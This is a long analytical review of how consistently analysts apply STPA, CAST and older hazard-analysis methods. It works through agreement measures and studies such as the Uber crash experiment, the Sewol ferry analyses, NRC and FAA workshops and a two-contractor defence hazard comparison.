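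Crall (2023) proves a similar result for MCC in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*. The limit is the square root of the product of the two overlap shares, here √(0.50 × 0.40) = 0.45. Crall was considering software that draws boxes around objects in photographs, where the number of boxes it correctly leaves undrawn is practically endless. He notes that ecologists had already encountered the problem. A comparison of where two meadow flowers grow should not depend on how many swamps and city streets the survey includes.

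The number of rows in Thomas's STPA procedure depends on which variables the analyst includes, so it is not a sound basis for counting correct rejections. The train door's "open" command has 24 rows, but adding a variable for whether the platform lights are on would raise the number of possible rows to 48. If the lighting makes no difference to safety, the analyst merges the extra rows and ends up with the same six UCAs. The number of correct rejections still goes up, although no one has looked for a new danger.

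For open-ended lists, the Jaccard index or the F-measure is a safer choice than MCC or kappa. Jaccard and the F-measure don't correct for chance agreement, but two teams writing detailed UCAs in their own words are unlikely to match often by chance. Chance matters more when teams tick boxes in a short table. If the table has only 50 boxes, a Jaccard index of 0.29 is about what these teams would get by ticking at random, and their MCC is correctly zero.

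### Giving everyone the same list

Researchers can give correct rejections a definite meaning by fixing the possible answers in advance. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives a language model the hazards and losses of five example systems, and the model only has to decide which hazard leads to which loss. Each of the 75 hazard-loss pairs is either linked or not, so a correct rejection is an unlinked pair that the model also marks as unlinked.

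*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* takes this approach with human analysts. For CAST, the researchers gave participants 17 contributing factors from an accident and a control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms. Participants had to match each factor to a mechanism and classify the type of failure. The researchers supplied the factors to isolate the effect of the method.

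This task tests whether people sort the same material in the same way. The participants did not have to draw the control structure or discover what went wrong, so most of the differences that arise between STPA teams could not appear. Low agreement would suggest a problem with the sorting, but no result would show how well people search for hazards, and even high agreement would not mean that two teams doing the whole analysis themselves would find the same ones.

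Even with a fixed list, some thresholds are easier to meet than they look. For AcciMap, another of the methods in the study, participants placed each factor on one of eight levels of the system. When two analyses put a factor on the same level, the researchers counted one hit and seven correct rejections. When the analyses put it on different levels, the researchers counted one miss, one false alarm and six correct rejections for the levels that neither used. If two analysts each used one level per factor and disagreed about every factor, their false alarm rate would be 1/(1 + 6), or 0.14, and the researchers treated anything below 0.20 as acceptable. The hit rate would be zero, which reflects the disagreement much better.

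### What to report

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, complains that many studies omit information readers need to interpret their results. The use of different scores also makes interpretation harder. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, list percentage agreement, Pearson's correlation, an index of concordance and Cohen's kappa among the measures ergonomics researchers have used, along with measures from signal detection theory. A reader can't convert one reported score into another, but can calculate any of the overlap scores from the number of matches and the number of entries unique to each team.

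A study that uses MCC, kappa or a false alarm rate should also state how many entries it counted as possible and who decided this. If that number is disputable, the study can give the score for several values, as in the table above. It should report agreement on losses, hazards, control structures, UCAs and loss scenarios separately, since a single average could hide the step at which the teams diverged. If there are more than two teams, it should report the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. It should also state what the teams received at the start, because a shared control structure makes agreement on UCAs much easier.

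A report on the two imaginary teams might read:

Both teams worked from the same documents and drew their own control structures. Team A listed 20 UCAs and Team B listed 25. Two matchers, who did not know which team had written which entry, paired UCAs that led to the same safety constraint. Each accepted ten pairs, seven of them the same, and after discussion they settled on ten, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.29. The index would be 0.18 with only the pairs that both matchers first accepted, and 0.41 with every pair that either accepted. Of the 25 unmatched entries, nine differ from an entry on the other list only in level of detail, four appear in the other analysis under a different controller, and twelve have no counterpart. The paper gives no MCC, because the teams could write any UCA they liked and there is therefore no meaningful count of correct rejections. The appendix prints both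 lists.

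## Reliability studies of STPA and its accident-analysis counterpart

Researchers have rarely measured how consistently people apply STPA. In the main experiment on STPA, researchers had analysts do the analysis twice and compared their results with those of experts, but did not compare the analysts with one another. The best evidence on agreement between analysts is one experiment with ten analysts and one comparison of four published studies, both on CAST, the related method for accidents that have already happened.

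### STPA analysts against themselves and the experts

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA alongside two other methods for finding risks before an accident. Analysts using EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links) map the links between people, tasks and information and consider what happens if a link breaks. Those using Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) start from a network of tasks and look for new risks that arise when existing ones interact.

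The researchers measured intra-rater reliability (agreement with the analysts' own earlier work) and criterion validity (agreement with the experts). All three methods were rated "weak to moderate" on both, with no statistically significant difference between them. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, the CAST experiment, the same research group calls a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. If the words mean the same in both studies, STPA analysts had an MCC of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on both measures.

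STPA identified more risks than the other two methods. That may be a real advantage, but the number of entries also depends on the format a method requires, and STPA requires analysts to examine every command in four ways.

A longer list does not necessarily get a higher MCC. Suppose there are 200 possible risks and the experts list 40 of them. An analyst who lists 30 risks, 18 of them on the experts' list, scores 0.42. Another who lists 60, 27 of them on the experts' list, scores 0.41. The second analyst found nine more of the experts' risks but also listed 33 that the experts did not, compared with 12 for the first. Most safety engineers would prefer the second list, because an unnecessary entry takes some time to review, while a missing one can leave a danger without a safeguard.

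Some of those extra entries may not be mistakes. In a test of Net-HARMS that Dallat and Salmon report in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, subject matter experts' review of the participants' false alarms suggested that these might be credible risks. If the same is true of STPA, its validity score is too low by an unknown amount.

The validity score is also a poor measure of how far two STPA analysts would agree. Two analysts can score equally well against the experts without sharing a single finding, like the two teams that each found a different half of the train door's unsafe control actions.

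The reliability score is a better guide. Anything that makes an analyst's results change over a few weeks will presumably also make two analysts' results differ, and the two may also hold different views. Analysts would therefore probably agree with each other less than with their own earlier results. This is only an inference for STPA, and when the same research group measured both kinds of agreement for CAST, it did not find the expected gap.

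### Ten analysts and one fatal crash

On 18 March 2018 an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. For *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, researchers in Queensland, Australia, had people who work in safety and human factors analyse this crash with CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet. AcciMap sorts the causes of an accident by level, from government down to equipment, and draws links between them. AcciNet, which was new at the time, attaches causes to a network of tasks.

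The researchers ran the experiment in one-day workshops in October 2020 and repeated them about four weeks later. For each method, participants received training, practised for half an hour in small groups on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then spent an hour analysing the Uber crash alone under exam conditions. Forty-three people came to the first workshop. Seven dropped out before the second and six left incomplete data, so 30 remained.

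The researchers call these 30 people "expert analysts", but only two of them rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training. Most had a postgraduate degree, and two-thirds reported at least medium expertise in systems thinking, so they were more like capable professionals learning a new method than practised users of it.

To compare participants with each other, the researchers used the second-workshop analyses of ten of the 30, who had at least five to ten years' experience in the field. Each method involved two tasks. In the first, participants placed contributing factors from a prepared list in a model of the system. The second differed by method. The table gives the median results.

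| | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors on the list | 17 | 37 | 35 |
| Where participants could place each factor | 14 control and feedback mechanisms | 8 levels | 19 tasks |
| Second task | Classify each failure | Draw links between factors | Classify each factor |
| Hit rate, placing factors | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate, second task | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| MCC, both tasks together | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

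For CAST, a hit rate of 0.61 means that two typical analysts put about ten of the 17 factors on the same mechanism. Random placement would have produced agreement on about one, so the analysts clearly shared some basis for their choices. They still disagreed on about seven, even though they had been given all the factors and the complete diagram. If disagreements in placing and classifying are unrelated, two analysts would both place and classify only about a third of the factors the same way (0.61 × 0.56 = 0.34).

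The researchers set a hit rate above 0.80 as acceptable. They compared each of the ten analysts with the other nine, giving 90 comparisons for each method. With CAST, 14 of the 90 (16 per cent) passed the threshold for placing factors and three (3 per cent) passed it for classifying them. Earlier studies of this kind have used thresholds of 70 to 80 per cent, but the choice makes little difference here because the median for the two CAST tasks together was 0.57.

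All three methods easily met the threshold for false alarms, which the researchers themselves put down to the large number of correct rejections.

CAST's lead over the other two methods was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treated the 90 comparisons as independent. Half of the values are duplicates, because MCC is the same in both directions. Removing them would halve the test statistic from 39.0 to 19.5, still above the 13.8 needed for significance at that level.

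A bigger problem is that the remaining 45 pairs come from only ten people, so one analyst with unusual habits affects nine pairs, a fifth of the total. CAST probably did produce more agreement than the other methods for these ten analysts, but the gap might have been noticeably larger or smaller with another ten.

The gap between CAST and AcciMap also came mostly from the second task. Their scores for placing factors were close, 0.61 for CAST and 0.57 for AcciMap, although CAST offered more places to choose from. The second task differed greatly between the two methods. CAST users chose a classification from a list, while AcciMap users had to decide which of 37 factors influenced which others. Those factors form 666 possible pairs, and two analysts typically agreed on about a quarter of the links.

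CAST, as the researchers tested it, had no such task. STPA has a similar one in its fourth step, where analysts connect causes into a loss scenario, so the AcciMap result may be a better guide than the CAST result to how much analysts' loss scenarios would differ. Nobody has tested this directly.

### The same person a month later

All 30 participants repeated their analyses after four weeks. The ten who used CAST were not much more consistent with their own earlier analyses than they were with each other.

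| CAST result | Same person, four weeks apart (mean of 30 people) | Different people (median of 90 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, placing factors | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Hit rate, classifying failures | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| MCC, both tasks together | 0.47 | 0.49 |

On classification, people agreed with colleagues more than with their own earlier answers, but the two columns measure slightly different things. The self-agreement column compares answers from before and after a second round of training, and the participants may have learned something in between. The column for agreement between colleagues compares only the later answers of ten people picked for their experience. One column also gives means and the other medians.

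Even so, given these figures, it is hard to attribute all the disagreement between analysts to their different backgrounds. A systems engineer and a human factors specialist may well see a crash differently, but some of the difference between their reports would also appear if either of them repeated the analysis. Analysts in the STPA experiment also reproduced their own results only weakly to moderately.

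Participants' hit rates for placing factors varied widely, with a gap of 0.88 between the most and least consistent. Since hit rates lie between 0 and 1, the least consistent participant repeated at most 12 per cent of their placements, or about two factors out of 17, while the most consistent repeated at least 88 per cent. The average hit rate of 0.66 is therefore a poor guide to how consistent any particular analyst will be.

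AcciMap and AcciNet had almost the same overall MCC for self-agreement as CAST, at 0.49 and 0.48 respectively. When the researchers compared different people, CAST's score stayed about the same, while the scores for AcciMap and AcciNet fell by 0.14 or more. CAST seems to have given different people more of a common basis for their answers without making individuals more consistent with themselves.

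### What a ready-made control structure leaves untested

The researchers gave every participant the same finished control structure, which may account for part of that common basis. They suggest that this and CAST's simple list of failure types might explain why CAST did better, and they say agreement would have been worse if participants had drawn their own control structures.

The missing stage matters a great deal for STPA. In the train door example, one extra controller on one team's diagram alone limited the overlap to 0.40, and the CAST experiment could not have detected such a difference.

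Each missing stage would give analysts another chance to disagree, and a rough calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose two analysts draw their own control structures, and only 60 per cent of the factors belong to a mechanism that appears in both. Even if they agree about those factors as often as the CAST participants did, they will place only 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.37 of the factors alike. If they also have to find the factors themselves and have only half of them in common, the figure falls to about 0.18. The 60 per cent and the half are invented, and mistakes at one stage may not be independent of mistakes at another.

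Agreement was probably also lower because the participants were new to CAST, had an hour for each analysis and worked alone. A real investigation can last months, and its members can argue until they agree on one version. The researchers recommend repeating the test with highly trained analysts, longer training and teams, and they expect groups to give more stable results. CAST users could therefore exceed the median MCC of 0.49, which competent newcomers reached when somebody else had already completed the most open-ended parts of the work.

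Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, used the same materials and procedure to test accuracy. They compared participants' analyses with an expert analysis and concluded that none of the three methods gave satisfactory results. The scores were moderate and similar for all three. CAST users agreed with each other more than AcciMap users did, but had no comparable advantage in matching the experts. Some of what CAST users had in common may have been shared departures from the expert view.

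### Four published analyses of a ferry disaster

Some evidence comes from analysts who had no ready-made diagram. Several research teams analysed the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* on 16 April 2014, which killed 304 people. For example, Lee, Moh and colleagues (2017) used AcciMap in *Applying the AcciMap methodology to investigate the tragic Sewol Ferry accident*, and Kwon and Leveson (2017) used CAST in *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea*.

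Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared the causal factors in four studies of the sinking. Two of the studies used AcciMap and two used STAMP, the accident model behind CAST and STPA. The causal factors overlapped by 65 per cent between the two STAMP studies, 38 per cent between the two AcciMap studies, and 8 per cent across the two methods.

These percentages could be either the share of one study's factors that also appear in the other or the Jaccard index. The next table converts between the two, assuming both studies list the same number of factors.

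| Reported overlap | If it is the share of each list, the Jaccard index is | If it is the Jaccard index, the share of each list is |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (two STAMP studies) | 0.48 | 79% |
| 38% (two AcciMap studies) | 0.23 | 55% |
| 8% (across methods) | 0.04 | 15% |

STAMP does much better on either reading. But each STAMP study could have missed between a fifth and a third of the causes found in the others, depending on which reading is right.

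The percentages also depend on how the researchers matched the factors. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) reported 61 per cent for STAMP and 31 per cent for AcciMap in an earlier conference paper on the same accident, *Four studies, two methods and one accident*. These figures differ from the later ones by four and seven points, which is small compared with the gap between the methods, so the ranking is the same. The changes do suggest that a difference such as that between 61 and 65 per cent means little.

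A more serious limit is that there was only one pair of studies for each method. If the two STAMP authors thought alike or wrote at the same level of detail, their agreement could be wrongly attributed to the method. The CAST experiment gives some idea of how much chance could matter. The middle half of its comparisons covered a range of about 0.2 on the MCC scale for both CAST and AcciMap. If the scores were normally distributed with the medians and spreads that the researchers found, picking one pair at random for each method would put AcciMap ahead about one time in five, even though CAST did better overall. A single pair that favours STAMP is therefore modest evidence for it, although it fits the result of the larger experiment.

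The analysts in the four studies were also free to read the same investigation reports and each other's work, so their results may be less independent than those of people sitting an exam. This could help explain why the full analyses overlapped as much as they did, even though the analysts had to find the causes themselves. The 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the hit rate of 0.61 from the Uber experiment, because the first is based on causes that both analysts found and the second on causes that both participants put in the same place.

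Filho and colleagues call the 8 per cent a measure of "validity", but neither method served as a trusted reference for the other, as criterion validity usually requires. The low figure could mean that the two methods lead people to different causes, but it could also come partly from differences in wording. For an overloaded ferry, an AcciMap user might write "commercial pressure to carry more cargo" where a STAMP user writes "the regulator did not enforce the cargo limit". Some readers would count these as two views of the same problem and others as separate causes.

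The STAMP studies also made a wider range of recommendations, aimed at several levels of the system, while the AcciMap studies concentrated on the system as a whole. In the conference paper, however, Filho and colleagues concluded that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. The method and the analyst may both have influenced the recommendations, but four studies by different authors cannot separate the effect of a method from that of the person who chose it.

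### From past accidents to future ones

Filho and colleagues think STAMP did better because it is more structured. If they are right, STPA should benefit too, since it prescribes the parts of every unsafe control action (UCA) and the four types to look for. But so far the advantage has appeared only in comparisons of accident-analysis methods. When Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, STPA analysts were no more consistent with themselves than users of the other two methods.

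Analysts using STPA would probably agree less than those using CAST, because they don't have a known accident as a common starting point. Everyone who analysed the Uber crash knew that a car had hit a pedestrian, and each of the 17 factors was a possible part of the explanation. A team using STPA on the same car before it went on the road would have had to think of that crash, along with many others that never happened. One analyst might concentrate on pedestrians and another on what the car does when a sensor fails.

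The size of this effect is unknown. STPA's stricter format for UCAs could offset some of it, at least in the third step. Loss scenarios have a looser format and require the analyst to connect causes, so there is less to keep different analysts' results consistent.

Researchers have done little to narrow the uncertainty. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, only three earlier studies had examined the reliability or accuracy of accident analysis methods based on systems thinking: the *Sewol* comparison, the accuracy test of CAST and other methods, and a study of three teams using AcciMap in healthcare. Most comparisons instead assess how easy a method is to use and how useful its results are. *Models and methods for collision analysis*, for instance, reports a comparison of eight methods on the Uber crash, using systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical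 criteria.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of any of the three main studies. The closest work is a benchmarking project at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), in which six active teams tried out 16 accident analysis methods. Only one team tested CAST. Only four methods were tested by more than one team, and teams that assessed the same method did not always reach the same verdict on it.

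*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* outlines an experiment that would settle the matter for STPA, in which several analysts independently apply the method to one system and someone checks whether their UCAs and loss scenarios are similar. The paper treats this experiment as beyond its scope. To capture the differences that the CAST experiment left out, such a study would have to give the analysts only a description of the system and let them draw their own control structures. It would also need enough analysts to show how much agreement varies from pair to pair, and the researchers would have to match hundreds of freely worded entries by hand.

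## Classroom and industry exercises, and the record of older methods

Students in Stuttgart, staff of the US nuclear regulator, and specialists from aviation authorities have all done STPAs from the beginning, drawing their own control structures. In at least two of these exercises, different people or teams applied STPA to the same system. None of the published accounts gives the overlap between their results, so the only figures for two teams working on the same task come from older methods.

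### Three groups of students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart look for software safety requirements, which state what the software must or must not do. The experiment compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, the analyst starts from the components and considers how each could fail and what would follow.

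The researchers randomly split the students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training followed by two hours of analysis.

| System | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door controller | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

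This is a sensible way to compare methods, because an unusually strong group doesn't give any one method an advantage. But only one group applied STPA to each system. If Group A's STPA was very different from Group C's, the reason could be that a train door and a set of brakes need different requirements. Splitting the same 21 students into six groups of three or four would have put two groups in every cell of the table and allowed a direct comparison.

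STPA had the highest mean recall, at 0.443, against 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for fault tree analysis. The researchers define recall as the number of requirements a method produced, divided by the number that the three methods produced in total. A requirement that every group missed would therefore not lower any group's score.

The three means also add up to exactly 1. If the researchers had counted each distinct requirement once, any requirement that two groups found would have counted towards both scores, and the total would be above 1. Either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe when all three studied the same train door, or the researchers combined the lists without removing duplicates. If they left duplicates in, recall is each method's share of all the entries, and three identical lists would score 0.33 each.

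The published means, medians and standard deviations are consistent with 9 requirements from STPA, 6 from FMEA and 4 from fault tree analysis on one system; 5, 4 and 2 on another; and 4, 3 and 3 on the third. This reconstruction is a guess, and the real lists may have been longer, in the same proportions. If it is right, STPA produced the longest list for every system, which is a point in its favour but does not show whether another STPA group would have written the same list.

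STPA's recall had a small standard deviation, 0.038, across three scores of roughly 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47. Each score compares the length of one STPA group's list of requirements with the lengths of the lists from two groups that used other methods. The scores do not depend on what the requirements were, so their small spread does not show that the STPA groups agreed.

The researchers also measured coverage, the share of requirement types (such as those about missing input, wrong output or missing feedback) that a method produced. STPA averaged 0.70, FMEA 0.63 and fault tree analysis 0.40. Even if two groups analysed the same system, equal coverage would be weak evidence that they agreed. If there are ten types and each group covers seven, they may share only four. Within a shared type, such as missing feedback, one group may have written about the door sensor and the other about the emergency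 signal.

The time limit may also have affected the results. The STPA groups took an average of 116 of the 120 minutes available, compared with 88 for fault tree analysis and 94 for FMEA, and one STPA group appears to have used the full two hours. The students were also close to beginners, rating their own experience in safety analysis at a median of 2 out of 5. Two such groups might disagree partly because they ran out of time at different points in the analysis.

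Abdulkhaleq and Wagner came close to collecting data on agreement. Towards the end of each task, the seven members of a group compared their individual requirements and merged them into a common list. If the members had worked separately until then, they had produced seven STPA analyses of the train door, enough for 21 pairwise comparisons. The researchers scored only the merged lists. A teacher who repeated the exercise could collect the individual lists before the group merged them, with almost no extra work.

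Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared an FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA of the same system and concluded that the two gave similar results. They used only one STPA, and Sulaman was an author of both studies, so some of the similarity may come from the people rather than the methods.

This gap also weakens the comparisons between methods, because with one STPA per system nobody can tell whether a difference in findings is due to the method. Suppose an STPA team and an FMEA team share 40 per cent of their findings. If two STPA teams would share 80 per cent, the choice of method probably matters a great deal, but if they would also share only 40 per cent, the difference may have nothing to do with the method.

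### Parallel teams at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran exercises that came much closer to a test. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes seminars and workshops that about 60 NRC staff attended in August and September 2021. Their expertise ranged from electrical engineering to cybersecurity, and their experience from summer jobs to more than 20 years.

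The workshop organisers randomly assigned people to groups of two to eight. The groups applied STPA to two real nuclear industry systems. Each system contained flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed and that had led to real events. The groups learned this only after handing in their results.

Every group found real flaws. Thomas also reports that teams of about four or more people produced "the most consistent results". One of his main findings is that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results.

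Thomas's workshop exercise used random groups, a shared system and the whole method, as a test of reproducibility should. However, he does not report how many groups there were, how he judged their consistency, or how many findings any two groups shared. Only participants can access the workshop materials, so outsiders can't work out the overlap themselves.

It is also unclear whether "consistent" means that the groups wrote similar reports or only that they found the same known flaws. Groups can find the same flaws and still write very different reports. Suppose two groups each list 30 UCAs and share only the three that correspond to known flaws. Both groups have found the flaws, but they share only 3 of 57 distinct UCAs, a Jaccard index of 0.05.

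The observation about team size is believable on either reading, because larger teams tend to agree more even if their members are no better at the work. Suppose each analyst independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given UCA, and a team keeps everything its members find. A team of *n* people then finds a share *q* = 1 − 0.7ⁿ of the UCAs, and two such teams have a Jaccard index of about *q*/(2 − *q*).

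| People in each team | Share of UCAs each team finds | Jaccard index between two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Real teams will probably not do as well as this. Team members influence each other, and a team has to settle on one control structure, which can leave out the ideas of a member who had a different one in mind. Some UCAs are also much harder to find than others. If each analyst has only a 2 per cent chance of finding a UCA, a team of eight will find about 15 per cent of such UCAs, and the index for two such teams falls to 0.08. Large teams may therefore agree well on the obvious UCAs but hardly at all on the obscure ones.

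In one of the seminars, participants also applied STPA individually to a real control system, within a limited time and scope. The facilitator, an STPA expert, reviewed each person's results. According to Thomas, all the participants managed to draw a simple control structure and identify basic UCAs, key assumptions and loss scenarios. These results show that NRC staff could learn the method quickly, but not whether their control structures were similar.

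All the workshop groups could ask an expert facilitator questions, and participants considered this important. Because every group had this help, the workshops can't show how much difference it made. A facilitator can make the groups' reports more alike by clearing up a misunderstanding about what counts as a control action, which is a real source of disagreement. Hinting that a group has forgotten the maintenance technician also makes its report more like the others, but the groups are then no longer independent.

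According to Thomas, facilitators generally review the results of an STPA project for gaps, during the work and at the end. If the same person reviews two teams' results, anything that person tends to overlook is more likely to be missing from both reports. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he is well qualified to spot mistakes in applying the method but is not a neutral judge of how well it works.

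The NRC participants were enthusiastic, and all of them expected STPA to produce insights that the agency's current processes would miss. But in a section they wrote themselves, they cautioned that a safety analysis depends on the competence of the people performing it, and said they needed much more practice to understand how sensitive the results are to that competence. They also lacked criteria for deciding whether a company's analysts were qualified. The workshops didn't resolve either issue, and both matter when a regulator receives an STPA from a company it has never dealt with.

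### Aviation authorities and an engine controller

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report on a similar project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It involved about 20 FAA specialists and others from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA. The participants applied STPA to real systems in groups and alone, and handed in individual projects for discussion.

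The organisers compared these findings with the conclusions of earlier teams that had used standard methods, and with safety problems later found in service. They report no comparison between one STPA analyst and another. Most of the project's conclusions come from surveys. For example, all the participants who answered thought that STPA offers something beyond current practice. They may be right, but their agreement doesn't show that different analysts would find the same hazards with it.

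Thomas and Van Houdt say that success is limited unless people have training in STPA and practice on real projects, and that the team typically also needs an experienced facilitator. A facilitator usually needs years of experience leading large, successful projects. In one industry case they summarise, the aerospace company L3Harris found it difficult to train people effectively without experienced instructors.

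If this is right, an experiment with newcomers would understate how much well-led professionals agree, and a good result from a well-led team would not carry over to a company where two engineers worked to a deadline with only the handbook. However, the evidence for the facilitator's effect is professional experience, because the project did not compare teams with and without a facilitator.

An appendix to the report summarises about 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. Only one of them was meant to measure consistency between practitioners. In that one, the aerospace institute INTA and others used an aircraft engine control system as a case study for people with standard STPA training. Rolls-Royce had presented an STPA of the same system in 2014, after the system had passed its standard safety reviews and flown for two years. That analysis identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour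 and led to several late design changes.

Thomas and Van Houdt report that STPA "consistently" identified the flaws in this system, including a subtle, potentially catastrophic one that the standard process had overlooked. This exercise comes closest of all to testing whether different analysts get the same results, but they do not say how many people took part or how many found each flaw.

As they describe it, the result concerns particular flaws, not whole analyses. It is still useful, since a method that reliably catches a catastrophic flaw is worth having even if the rest of each report varies. But an earlier STPA had already found these flaws, so they were of a kind that STPA can find. A fairer set would include flaws found in some other way, such as through an accident or a test.

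### Two contractors with the same requirements

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, reports the kind of figures that the STPA exercises lack. Two companies were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. Both had to identify the hazards, working from the same user requirements and safety standard.

The two companies used checklists, experience from similar projects, and HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a design and asks how the system could deviate from what its designers intended. They also spent similar amounts of time on the three recorded tasks closest to hazard identification, 344 hours at one company and 350 at the other.

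Independent safety auditors matched the two lists of hazards halfway through this phase of the project and again at the end. The first four rows of the table come from the study, and the last is derived from them.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on Contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on Contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On either list | 56 | 46 |
| Jaccard index | 0.39 | 0.76 |

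Halfway through, two experienced teams had in common well under half of the hazards they had found between them. By the end, they had about three-quarters in common. Caseley and colleagues think the increase may show that the analyses were maturing.

The matching may also have changed, because a different auditor did the second comparison without seeing the results of the first. This could explain most of the rise but not all of it, because even if the first auditor had matched all 33 of Contractor 2's hazards, the index would have been only 33/45, or 0.73. If anything from the first comparison reached the contractors, that would also have made their lists more alike.

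The auditors had to make the same sort of decisions as anyone matching two STPAs. They paired "Exposure to excessive noise" with "High audible noise level", although the second could mean that an enemy might hear the equipment. They paired three of Contractor 1's entries, on stress, poor training and poor technical manuals, with the single entry "Human error" on the other list. The easy pairs took very little time, and one-to-many matches like this one caused the most difficulty.

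Some of the omitted hazards were surprisingly ordinary. Contractor 2 had no entry for excessive vibration, and Contractor 1 had none for inadequate ventilation. The comparison also let the Ministry tell the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions.

Part of the disagreement arose because the two companies were designing different products. One design, for example, used more toxic materials than the other. Two teams analysing the same design might therefore do better than 0.76. But these analysts were experienced and had checklists and hundreds of hours, and teams without those advantages might do worse.

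The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they both found, which is half of all 46 hazards. They differed by one level on seven, by two levels on three, and by three levels on two, which is the distance between "negligible" and "catastrophic". The four steps of STPA do not include a severity rating, so teams have one fewer thing to disagree about unless their company adds a rating.

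These lists are hard to match to any one part of an STPA. The contractors' lists were several times as long as a typical STPA hazard list and included entries such as "Inadequate training", which an STPA analyst would treat as a cause. As a benchmark, 0.76 is probably too low for STPA's hazard lists and too high for its loss scenarios.

### From hazards to their causes

Suokas's experiments on HAZOP at the Technical Research Centre of Finland, published in 1985, give some support to the idea that agreement falls as an analysis becomes more detailed. He measured reliability as the number of items one person or team found, divided by the total number found by all participants combined. According to a summary by Caseley and colleagues, reliability for hazards reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies. It dropped to as low as 50 per cent when he included the events that could lead to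 an accident and the standing conditions that made one more likely.

This score gives higher values than the Jaccard index. If two teams have lists of equal length and each scores *r*, their Jaccard index is 2*r* − 1. A reliability of 80 per cent then corresponds to an index of 0.60, and one of 50 per cent corresponds to zero, which means the teams found nothing in common. With more teams, a reliability of 50 per cent can reflect more agreement. If many teams each find a random half of the items, any two of them will have an index of about 0.33. Suokas's lowest figure could therefore mean anything from complete disagreement to moderate overlap, depending on how many analysts took part.

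On real data from the two-contractor study, Suokas's formula gives higher scores than the Jaccard index. Halfway through the study, the contractors' reliabilities were 80 and 59 per cent by Suokas's formula, and their Jaccard index was 0.39. At the end, the reliabilities were 87 and 89 per cent, and the index was 0.76.

Whatever the exact level, the drop in agreement matters for STPA because STPA also moves from hazards to their causes. If STPA behaves like HAZOP, two teams will agree most about their hazards and least about their loss scenarios. A company that compared only the teams' lists of hazards would then get a reassuring figure but might learn little about agreement on the loss scenarios, which designers use to decide what to fix.

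Suokas also found that HAZOP identified 89 per cent of the hazards it was designed to look for, measured against those found in the experiment, and 71 per cent of those that appeared in accident reports. The analysts' own findings were the more lenient standard in this case, which is a reason for caution about the recall scores in the Stuttgart experiment.

In another of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. A result from one person is weak evidence, and a short list may contain the hazards that matter most. But the result gives some reason to doubt any study that uses one expert's analysis as the reference.

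### When the result is a number

In the chemical industry, analysts often go on to estimate how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do, which is called quantitative risk assessment. In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers write that analysts working independently can get results that differ by orders of magnitude, particularly if they do not account properly for uncertainty. Pasman and Rogers attribute the differences to the analysts' different assumptions, data and background knowledge.

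The two kinds of figure measure different things, although this disagreement sounds far worse than the two contractors'. Suppose two teams assess a chemical plant. Both list the same nine accident scenarios and expect each to happen once in a million years. The second team also lists a tenth, which it expects once in ten thousand years. The teams share nine scenarios out of ten, a Jaccard index of 0.90, but the second team's estimate of the total accident rate is about 12 times the first team's.

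STPA does not produce accident rates, so two STPA teams can't arrive at rates that differ by a factor of twelve, as two quantitative assessments can. One team can still list a scenario that the other leaves out. A twelvefold gap in a quantitative assessment would prompt somebody to look for the reason, but two STPA reports that share nine of ten scenarios would look almost identical, even if the tenth were the most dangerous.

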